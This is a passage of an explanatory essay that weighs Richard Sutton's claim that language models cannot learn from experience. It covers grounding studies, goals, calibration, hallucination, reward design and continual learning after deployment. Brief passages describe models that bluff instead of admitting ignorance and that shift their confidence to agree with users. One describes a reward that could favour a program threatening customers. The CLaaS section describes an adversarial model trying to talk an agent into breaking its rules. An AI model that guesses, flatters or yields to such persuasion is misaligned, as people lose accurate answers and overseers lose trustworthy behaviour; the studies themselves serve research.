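They conclude that a system needs neither pictures nor a body to refer to things, and that having them isn't enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The recordings would contain far more about the world than text does, but Sutton could still object to this network as he does to language models, because none of the recorded actions would be its own.

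### What text leaves out

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the world a network can learn from text by comparing models' descriptions of concepts with people's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. Some ratings covered features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, including the sense of their own body, or through movements of five parts of the body.

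The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
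| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether, the models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features. Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate most closely with sight, and this association explained 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 and Gemini differed from the older models in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

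All four models are now old. The test also measures how well a model predicts people's reports of their experience, so more reports can improve the score without any new contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of this kind. Its similarity to people rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped much less with the ratings, so the improvement was partly specific to the task.

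Newer models still differ from people in what they mention unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. When the models instead rated how strongly words relate to things like colour, touch or emotion, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better at the ratings but not reliably better at the lists. The models evidently contain more information about these aspects of a concept than they produce unprompted.

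None of this shows that the models are wrong about the world, since a system could predict events very well without representing justice as people do. The models' weakness on movement matters most for Sutton's argument. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movement less often in words. People seldom write down how they wave their hands or move their eyes, which were Sutton's examples of what infants learn by trying.

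### Two identical maps

Suppose a network did learn everything that text could teach it. Would it still matter that its knowledge was second-hand? Imagine two identical maps of a coast. A surveyor made one by sailing along the shore and measuring the water's depth, and a copyist made the other from hers. Because the maps are identical, a ship is equally safe with either.

A copyist can even be more accurate than the surveyors he copies, by averaging their positions. If ten surveyors each misplace a rock by about 50 metres, and their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 50/√10, or about 16 metres. But averaging won't remove an error they all share, such as one caused by using the same faulty tables.

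Suppose a surveyor maps a coast and a copyist copies her map. If a storm then cuts a new channel through a sandbank, both maps will be wrong in the same place. The surveyor can go out, find deep water where her map shows sand, and correct it, but the copyist won't find the error by comparing his copy with the original. Pretraining is much like the copyist's check, because it corrects a network wherever its predictions differ from the text. It may expose a mistake in one source if other sources disagree, but it can't expose a mistake that appears in all of them.

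The surveyor's advantage after the storm comes from observing the coast and being able to change her map, not from having made it. If she retires and leaves the map in a drawer, it will be as out of date as the copy. A captain who buys the copy and measures the depth as he sails can find the new channel and pencil it in. A reinforcement learner with frozen weights is in the same position as the retired surveyor, however much experience went into its training.

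Making the map teaches the surveyor things the map doesn't show. She learns how to measure a coast, and she remembers which parts she measured in fog. A copyist could learn some of this from manuals and her notes, just as the agent in the five-variable worlds learned how to experiment from recordings of an expert. But without her notes, he won't know which parts of his map to doubt.

Internal world models therefore show that language models learn something about the world, but not that they can find and repair their own mistakes. A world model provides part of what this requires, because a system can detect a surprising event only if it has a prediction to compare it with. Suppose the city opens a new street, and the taxi network is given a route that uses it. If the network had assigned that turn a probability of 0.001, the log loss on it is about 6.9, a clear sign that either the route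 or the network's map is wrong. Software could record that number and use it to correct the network. In ordinary use, no software does this, so the street stays missing from the map in the network's weights.

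## Goals, rewards and being wrong

The taxi network whose map lacks a new street is wrong about the city, although it has no goals. Sutton seems to rule this out. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse," he told Patel.

That is true of actions, since turning left is neither right nor wrong until somebody decides where the taxi should go. Predictions are different, as Sutton acknowledged in the interview. He said an agent building a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what happens, so "there's ground truth". He later added that the agent does not learn this model from reward. A prediction can therefore be wrong even if nothing depends on it, and the premise applies only to a language model's actions.

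### What Sutton means by a goal

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." McCarthy thought intelligence came in degrees and called some programs "somewhat intelligent". He also expected that a machine that improved by reading and by experience would eventually work, though programs of the time understood too little language to learn much from reading. So he saw no conflict between his definition and learning from text.

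Sutton left out "in the world" when he gave Patel the definition, but he came back to the idea when he said that next-token prediction is not a goal because it doesn't change the world. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) wrote that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals rather than to mimic people, and that a goal is well expressed as maximising a number the agent receives from outside. He also accepts that intelligence comes in degrees. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more than Mowshowitz thought Sutton's definitions allowed.

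Sutton took an even broader view of goals in an earlier essay, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016). He argued that having a goal is a property of the relationship between a system and an observer, rather than of the system itself. A system has a goal for someone who understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who does best to think of it as trying to keep the house warm, but not for a repairman, who has to think about its parts. Sutton published the idea again in a 2020 journal article, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

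By this definition, many deployed language models have goals. Someone using a coding assistant can predict much of what it does by assuming it is trying to make her program work. Its developers understand its mechanism little better than she does, because they can read every weight but seldom know what the weights do together.

Sutton's 2001 notes contain a stricter test, taken from the psychologist William James, who considered varying the means to reach a fixed end the mark of a mind. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog tries one thing after another until it gets round the jar. A coding assistant that tries a second repair when the first fails behaves like the frog. A base model predicting a passage does not, because its probabilities don't affect which token comes next. The training program fits the test better than the model does, because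 it keeps changing the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

### Objectives, goals and standards

Patel's answer that next-token prediction is the model's goal therefore describes what the training program optimizes for, while the network itself may have a different goal or none.

The objective that shaped a system can differ from the goal it pursues and from the standard others judge it by. Evolution shaped a monk's brain by favouring ancestors who reproduced, but he has taken a vow of celibacy and wants to live a holy life, and his abbot judges him by the rules of the order. A base model's training objective is low log loss, while its users judge its answers by whether they are true or useful. Whether the model pursues any goal of its own is a separate question.

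Sutton was right that an objective need not be a goal, but standards apply to many things without goals. A dictionary can misspell a word, and a map can put a rock in the wrong place. He could reply that such standards don't help a dictionary correct itself, and that a learner needs a standard it can apply to its own actions. That requirement is a better premise than the one he gave Patel, and it makes feedback more important than the goal.

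### Levels of optimisation

The monk comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander argues that people who call a language model just a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it.

He describes the human brain as the product of two nested processes. Evolution selected genes, but genes can't hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input and adjusting when they get it wrong. In his comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction.

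Neither process determines the content of a thought. Someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, or about predicting her teacher's next word, even if both help to explain why she can add. Alexander gives an example from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. Training to predict tokens produced this geometric method, which is very different from a table of which token usually follows which.

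The argument shows that a model trained only to predict may do more than predict, so a model trained on log loss could have goals. It doesn't show that any base model has them. Evolution gave people hunger, pain and fear, which make some outcomes better than others for them. The comparison with evolution doesn't show what, if anything, pretraining gives a model in their place.

Alexander concedes that humans and AI systems may differ in important ways because they learned to predict different things, and this opens the way to a more serious objection. In one of his examples, a person faces a tiger, and her brain predicts the roar, the pounce and the pain. Her next sensations depend on whether she runs, while a network predicting a story about a tiger receives the same next word whatever it does. Sutton can therefore accept everything Alexander says about levels and still object to what the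 network learned to predict.

### Characters with goals

Another defence is that the goals are in the text. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus, proposes that a base model is like the laws of physics. The model has no goals, but it can continue the words of a detective who wants to catch a murderer or a chess player who wants to win, just as physics has no goals but governs animals that do. On this view, there is a right thing for even a pure predictor to say, because what the detective should ask next depends on what the detective wants.

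However, log loss rewards a model for portraying a detective plausibly, even if the detective fails to solve the case. Similarly, if a game record shows that a chess player is weak, the best prediction of their next move may be a blunder. The character's goal affects the text only as much as it affected the people who wrote such texts, so Sutton can describe the result as an imitation of someone with a goal.

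A character may also lack knowledge that its goal requires. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that plays Twenty Questions and says it has thought of an object, though it need not have settled on one. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies. The doctor who writes about a scan that nobody has looked at is a more dangerous example of this missing knowledge.

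The simulator view fits base models best. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely even if no human would have written them, so the trained model is no longer just predicting how a character would behave.

### Three kinds of error

A language model can be wrong by giving a low probability to the token that comes next, by saying something false, or by doing something that fails. The careless travel forum shows that the first two errors can occur separately. The best predictor of its posts gives "Sydney" a probability of 75% and "Canberra" 25%. If the post says "Sydney", the loss is only 0.29, though the statement is false. If the post says "Canberra", the loss is 1.39, because writers on this forum usually name the wrong city.

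Suppose a team at a pub quiz asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. The chatbot answers "Canberra", but the quizmaster's answer sheet has "Sydney", so the team loses a point. The chatbot's statement was true, but the action failed. The team would have scored if the chatbot had given the false answer "Sydney".

Only the failed action requires a goal, in this case winning the quiz. Log loss is measured only against the text, and whether the statement is true depends on facts about Australia. In practice, the three errors differ in how they are detected. The training program measures the loss on every token in pretraining, but a false statement produces no signal unless someone checks it. A failed action produces a signal only if the system observes the result, and the chatbot in the quiz never receives the result.

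### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Sutton also holds that language models can't detect their own errors. One way to test this is to check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Longer answers are harder to test, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share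 of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models, including some with fewer than a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models with further training were overconfident. Among three versions of one model, the version trained only on demonstrations was better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences. Training on demonstrations uses the log loss, unlike training on preferences.

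Nakkiran and colleagues explain why log loss has this effect. Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true proportions, so a model that gives its top answers 70% but is right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by being less confident, without learning anything new about the questions. Pretraining tends to find improvements this easy, provided that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It often can't do this when it has to reason first. Base models that worked through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 attempts gave a different one.

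So a base model acquires information about its own likely errors without having a goal. But this information comes from text, so it doesn't reveal a misconception that nearly all the authors share. In that case, all 50 answers may agree and be wrong.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates whether the chat format contributes to the loss of calibration after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence. Training on human preferences can also lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

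Reinforcement learning can improve calibration rather than worsen it if the reward encourages the model to express uncertainty honestly. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's own confidence in its answers as the reward, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting models also became better calibrated when their reward depended on real events.

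### Why models guess

Most rewards and tests do the opposite, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Pretraining is part of the cause, and would be even if every sentence in the training data were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. To estimate how many it hasn't learned, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates how much remains unseen from the share of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said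 "I don't know" would make no such errors, but would predict text poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

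p − 3(1 − p)

points if it answers, and 0 if it declines.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |

Without the penalty for wrong answers, answering is always better than declining. If developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, the scores become part of the objective that shapes the models. A model that bluffs may then be doing what its training favoured. Its training had a definition of success, but a badly chosen one.

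### What each reward is the truth about

Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a model a way for some of its own outputs to count as better than others, which Sutton found missing. He told Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. He therefore can't object to a reward merely because developers choose it, but rewards do differ in what they measure.

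Suppose a shop asks a language model to write a program that reminds customers about unpaid bills. A rater could compare two versions of the program, an automatic test could check whether the program picks out the right customers, or the shop could use it for a month and see how many bills people pay.

| Signal | What it is the truth about | How a bad program could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | What somebody wrote next | It resembles programs that people write |
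| Human preference | Which version the rater liked better | It comes with a convincing explanation |
| Verifiable reward | Whether the program passed a particular test | The test omits the case where it fails |
| Grounded reward | How many bills people paid after using it | It threatens customers, who pay and never return |

A preference rating is a fact about a person, so in Sutton's terms it is still about what people would say. It is the "prejudgement" that he and Silver object to, unless the rater has used the program first. The automatic test depends much less on opinion because the computer runs the code, but somebody had to decide what to test. Although the month's results come from customers, their value depends on what the shop chose to measure. Each row therefore has a ground truth, but even the grounded reward can favour a program the shop would regret using.

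### Mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he limited this concession to mathematics. He called mathematics "more like standard planning", whereas "the empirical world has to be learned."

In chess or formal mathematics, the rules determine what follows from every move. A proof checker can test millions of attempts, and any proof that passes is valid. Nobody has such a checker for a new drug. Chemists can calculate some of its effects, but they have to give it to patients to learn the rest. A simulator can replace some trials, but its accuracy is limited by what its builders already knew.

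Programming falls between the two. A computer executes code by fixed rules, so a test can settle whether a sorting function works, but whether customers respond to a reminder is an empirical question. A coding agent also encounters facts it could not have deduced from any rules, such as an undocumented fault in another company's software, and learns them by running the program and reading the error.

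The distinction is real, but developers can still train language models on empirical results. The forecasting models received rewards that depended on elections, prices and temperatures. Such rewards are slow, expensive and few. A drug trial may take years to produce one result, while a proof checker can respond within seconds.

### Sutton's talk on discovery

In a mid-2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton put the objection in a new form. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a scientific paper both novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes much of generative AI. A model's output is good when it stays close to the training data, because the data are good. When chance takes the output further away, it is new, but the model has no way to test whether it is any good.

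The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to produce different possibilities, test them, and keep those that work. Evolution, science and reinforcement learning all do this. Generative models produce plenty of variation, he said, but without evaluation a valuable novelty "flickers away and is lost". He granted that these models can be extremely useful for summaries, assistance or entertainment, where novelty is often not the aim.

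He then named systems that do have what discovery requires, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A proof checker tests AlphaProof's attempts. Claude Code can run the code it writes, read the errors and try again.

Claude Code is a striking choice because it is built on a language model first trained to predict text. If it is capable of discovery, beginning with human text doesn't prevent a system from learning which of its ideas work. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* makes this criticism. It accepts that a generator alone is not enough, but argues that Sutton's own examples show how to add the missing external test, such as a compiler or a proof checker. Few leading models are now purely generative in his sense. Developers train them with rewards after pretraining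 and deploy them with tools that return the results of their actions. Sutton's argument applies fully to a base model writing a single answer, which is not how most people use language models.

Even a base model's outputs provide some basis for evaluation. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the most common answer to a school mathematics problem was almost always right, so a program could select good answers without any outside check by keeping the most common one. This works because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. But the program would also keep a misconception that most attempts shared and discard an original idea that appeared only once.

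The Context also suggests, on the strength of a forum comment, that training with verifiable rewards has a limit, because it can only make more likely what the model already produces. Suppose a good idea appears in one attempt in a thousand. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of seeing it at all is

1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.8%

With a thousand attempts it is 63%. The limit therefore depends on how many attempts developers can run, and it can shift as training changes what the model tries. Experiments from 2025 had mixed results. Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models given enough attempts solved more problems than versions trained on verifiable rewards. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training on more varied tasks let models solve problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made.

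Sutton's new argument is more accurate than the premise he gave Patel. It doesn't require the system to have chosen its own goal, and it allows a person to do the evaluating, for instance by picking the best of several generated pictures. Under this argument, the difficulty lies where tests are weak. For example, Claude Code can find out within seconds that a program crashes, but not whether it will still be easy to maintain in five years.

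The talk leaves open a harder question about what the model retains. When Claude Code finds a repair that works, the corrected program stays in the user's files and the agent can save a note about what it learned, but the model's weights don't change.

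## Learning from consequences after deployment

A repaired program that stays in a user's files is a lasting result, but Sutton would not say that the model had learned anything. He told Patel that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and explained that they make no changes when something unexpected happens. A reply can be unexpected for a model without changing it, so whether a model is surprised and whether it changes need to be tested separately.

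### Measuring surprise

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why the leaves on her potted lemon tree are turning yellow, and it tells her to water the tree more. A week later she writes, "The leaves are falling off." The log loss used in pretraining could measure how unexpected this is. If the model gave "falling" a probability of 2% at that point in her message and "recovering" 40%, the loss on "falling" is 3.9, whereas "recovering" would have produced a loss of 0.9.

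The number partly depends on wording. A badly spelled report that the tree was thriving would also have a high loss. Asking the model beforehand how likely its advice is to work would give a cleaner measure. If its estimate is 80% and the advice fails, the surprise is −log 0.2, or about 1.6.

A model can answer questions well without predicting users' replies well. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes an experiment in which 11 open models wrote the user's next message in a conversation. Models that were more accurate on the tasks did not reliably write better follow-ups.

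A deployed model can be surprised in the sense that it gave a low probability to what happened. Sutton objects that the model doesn't change in response.

### What one failure leaves behind

The lemon tree's roots are actually rotting because its pot has no drainage hole. The lasting effect of the mistake on the chatbot depends on how the company runs the system.

| Where the failure is recorded | What changes | Who benefits | For how long |
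|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody | No time at all |
| The current conversation | The text the model reads before it answers | The woman | Until the conversation ends or grows too long |
| A stored memory | A note that software can add to later conversations | The woman, or everyone who shares the store | Until someone deletes the note or a search misses it |
| The next training run | The weights of a new model, very slightly | All users of the new model | From its release until later training undoes the change |
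| An immediate weight update | The weights of the model in use | Everyone who uses that copy | Until later updates overwrite it |

Within the first conversation, the model reads the woman's complaint and will probably ask about drainage. But if the model has fixed weights and no memory, she could start a new conversation a month later and get the same advice. A memory system might save the note "her lemon tree's pot does not drain". The next training run helps only if the developer keeps the conversation and trains on it, and even then it is one conversation among millions.

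### Is a change of context learning?

When Sutton complained that nothing changes, Patel replied that models already change their approach within their context. A model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, reject it as wrong and try another. In his essay after the interview, Patel pointed out that in-context learning emerged from training without anyone building it in. He suggested that if information could flow from one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) to the next, models might learn the flexibility that real continual learning needs. He also imagined using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to fine-tune itself, so that it could keep what no longer fits in the window.

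Sutton and Javed rejected this view of context in their August 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. Javed agreed that new text changes the model's state and therefore its next prediction, but he argued that the model learned how to respond to such a state during training. On his account, the woman's complaint puts the chatbot in a situation it already has a response for, and doesn't change what it knows about lemon trees.

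A much simpler predictor shows what is right in each position. To predict the next toss of a coin, it uses the fixed formula

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

Fixed weights don't rule out learning, because a predictor can learn while its formula stays the same. Before any tosses, the formula gives heads a probability of 1/2. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives 9/12, or 75%. The predictor has learned something about this coin, and it will keep what it learned as long as somebody keeps the count.

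But suppose a conjuror makes the coin alternate between heads and tails. The formula will keep giving about one half, however long the pattern lasts, because it can't represent alternation. A language model can represent far more patterns and would predict the alternation at once. It still has some limit of this kind, and Javed's argument is about what lies beyond that limit. He gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. He thinks this requires a change in what the brain has learned, not only in what it is currently attending to.

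The test Sutton gave Patel is whether the system changes when something unexpected happens. In-context learning passes this test for the length of a conversation, and Silver and Sutton also accepted it as one way for an agent to adapt. What is learned this way isn't permanent, but software outside the model can preserve some of it. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* made this point, saying that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) likewise defines an agent as learning continually if experience updates its stored state, its weights or both.

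Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much stored notes can help an agent. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agents dealt with simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store that it could search later. The agents' weights never changed. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times.

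When Mistral Large learned only whether it had succeeded, it completed 1.6 times as many attempts as it did without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it completed 2.6 times as many. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral Large also gained 22 percentage points from reading Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 7 from reading Mistral Large's.

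The tasks repeated, so some of this improvement came from the agent looking up answers to questions it had already seen. But even with the correct actions in its notes, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. To benefit from a note, the agent still has to find it, recognise that it applies and carry out the actions it describes.

### The big world hypothesis

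Sutton and Javed use what they call the big world hypothesis to explain why a system should need to learn after deployment, even if its developers have already trained it on almost everything people have written. In Javed's version, given in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function.

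A learner with little capacity does better by continually adapting than by settling on the best overall compromise. For example, a learner that can remember only one straight line can't use it to predict the height of an entire winding mountain road, but it can predict the height accurately wherever it is by redrawing the line every few metres. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops this conclusion formally.

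Bigger computers don't obviously remove the problem. The world contains other agents, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that two of the largest systems in the world could not fully model each other because they would be equally complex. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that more computing power lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to represent. The paper contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same underlying representation of reality. If the hypothesis is right, a sufficiently well-trained agent could cope with a new situation without further learning.

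The lemon tree suggests that both hypotheses are partly true. A model can learn once, for every tree, that waterlogged roots turn leaves yellow. But its training data doesn't include the fact that this woman's pot has no hole. Sutton made the same point to Patel about new employees, who become useful by learning what their particular clients and colleagues like, "as opposed to what average people like." This is a good argument for learning after deployment, but it doesn't show that the learning must go into the weights, since one line in a stored memory would record the missing hole. Weights matter more when the local knowledge is a skill that nobody could write down in a line, such as an engineer's feel for a badly documented program.

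### Models that learn from their users

Some products already update the weights of their deployed language models, although Sutton said these weights never change. When his interviewers at Sequoia Capital brought up Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, Javed accepted its models as examples of continual learning.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains it on these reactions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

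0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being right. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer, so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

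Tab is an awkward case for Sutton. It predicts what a person will do, the person's response tests the prediction, and the result changes the model's weights the same day.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns from longer exchanges. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests for unexpected damage. In a comparison with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but releasing new versions this often can produce many of them.

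Javed objects that Cursor pools the reactions of thousands or millions of people into each update. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would partly address his objection.

Pooling has advantages that he passes over. Sutton told Patel that sharing knowledge between copies of an agent would be a huge saving, although he also worried that knowledge from outside could corrupt the mind that received it. Whether pooling is better depends on the lesson. Every owner of a lemon tree should benefit from learning that more water can make yellow leaves worse, but only one needs to know about the missing hole. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes sorting such lessons before training. The model splits each user's feedback into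 separate points, then classifies each as a change to its default behaviour, a refinement that applies only under certain conditions, or nothing worth learning.

### Turning a reply into a weight update

Most replies in a conversation contain no rating at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from them that relies on in-context learning. They show the model the user's next message and ask how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known what was coming. The training signal for each token is

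log p(token | conversation and the user's next message) − log p(token | conversation)

Suppose the chatbot gave "more" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote "water it more". After reading that the leaves are falling off, it gives the same word a probability of 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes "more" less likely in similar situations. If the woman had instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, the two probabilities would be almost equal and the weights would hardly change.

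In this method, the model gets the correction from its context and the weight update makes it last, which is close to what Patel hoped for. The method also has the weaknesses of in-context learning, because a model that misreads a complaint will train itself on the misreading.

The researchers applied it to 14,000 real conversations. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how much people would like its answers, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a broad test of knowledge. A model half the size improved more on the first test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming problems. The people in these conversations were talking to older OpenAI models, so the trained models learned from the consequences of those models' answers rather than their own.

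A second experiment came closer to Sutton's idea of experience, because the model learned from replies to its own answers. The user was played by another language model, which wanted short, casual explanations for beginners. A judge preferred the updated model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

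*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared weight updates with in-context learning. The system, whose name stands for "continual learning as a service", records an agent's work, trains a small set of additional weights in the background, and loads them into the running model. The agent had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them and changed tactics as the agent improved. The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

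| Method | Final success | Loss on earlier scenarios (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | not applicable |
| Examples placed in the context | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Best standard reinforcement learning method | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 75.2% | 4.2 |

Weight updates nearly tripled the success rate here, while examples in the context didn't help. This supports Sutton and Javed, at least for one 8-billion-weight model on one task. Reusing old attempts for several updates made learning faster, but reusing them for too long made training collapse. An automatic check, not the opposing model's reaction, determined whether the agent had obeyed the rules.

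### Why new lessons destroy old ones

The last column of the table measures a mild form of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier. This happens because the network stores different pieces of knowledge in the same weights.

Suppose a tiny network estimates how many cups of water a plant needs each week. Its estimate for lemon trees is a shared number plus a lemon number, and its estimate for ferns is the same shared number plus a fern number, which is zero. It estimates 4 cups for both plants, which is right for ferns, but the lemon tree needs only 2. The error for the lemon tree is −2, and training changes each number in that estimate by the error times a step size.

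| | Shared number | Lemon number | Estimate for lemon trees | Estimate for ferns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After it, with both step sizes 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| After it, with step sizes 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.9 | −1.9 | 2 | 3.9 |

Both updates correct the advice on lemon trees, but the one with equal step sizes also ruins the advice on ferns, which nobody had mentioned. Companies such as Cursor avoid much of this damage by averaging over many users before each update. Each update then combines lessons about ferns and lemon trees, whereas an agent that learns from a single stream of experience gets those lessons one at a time.

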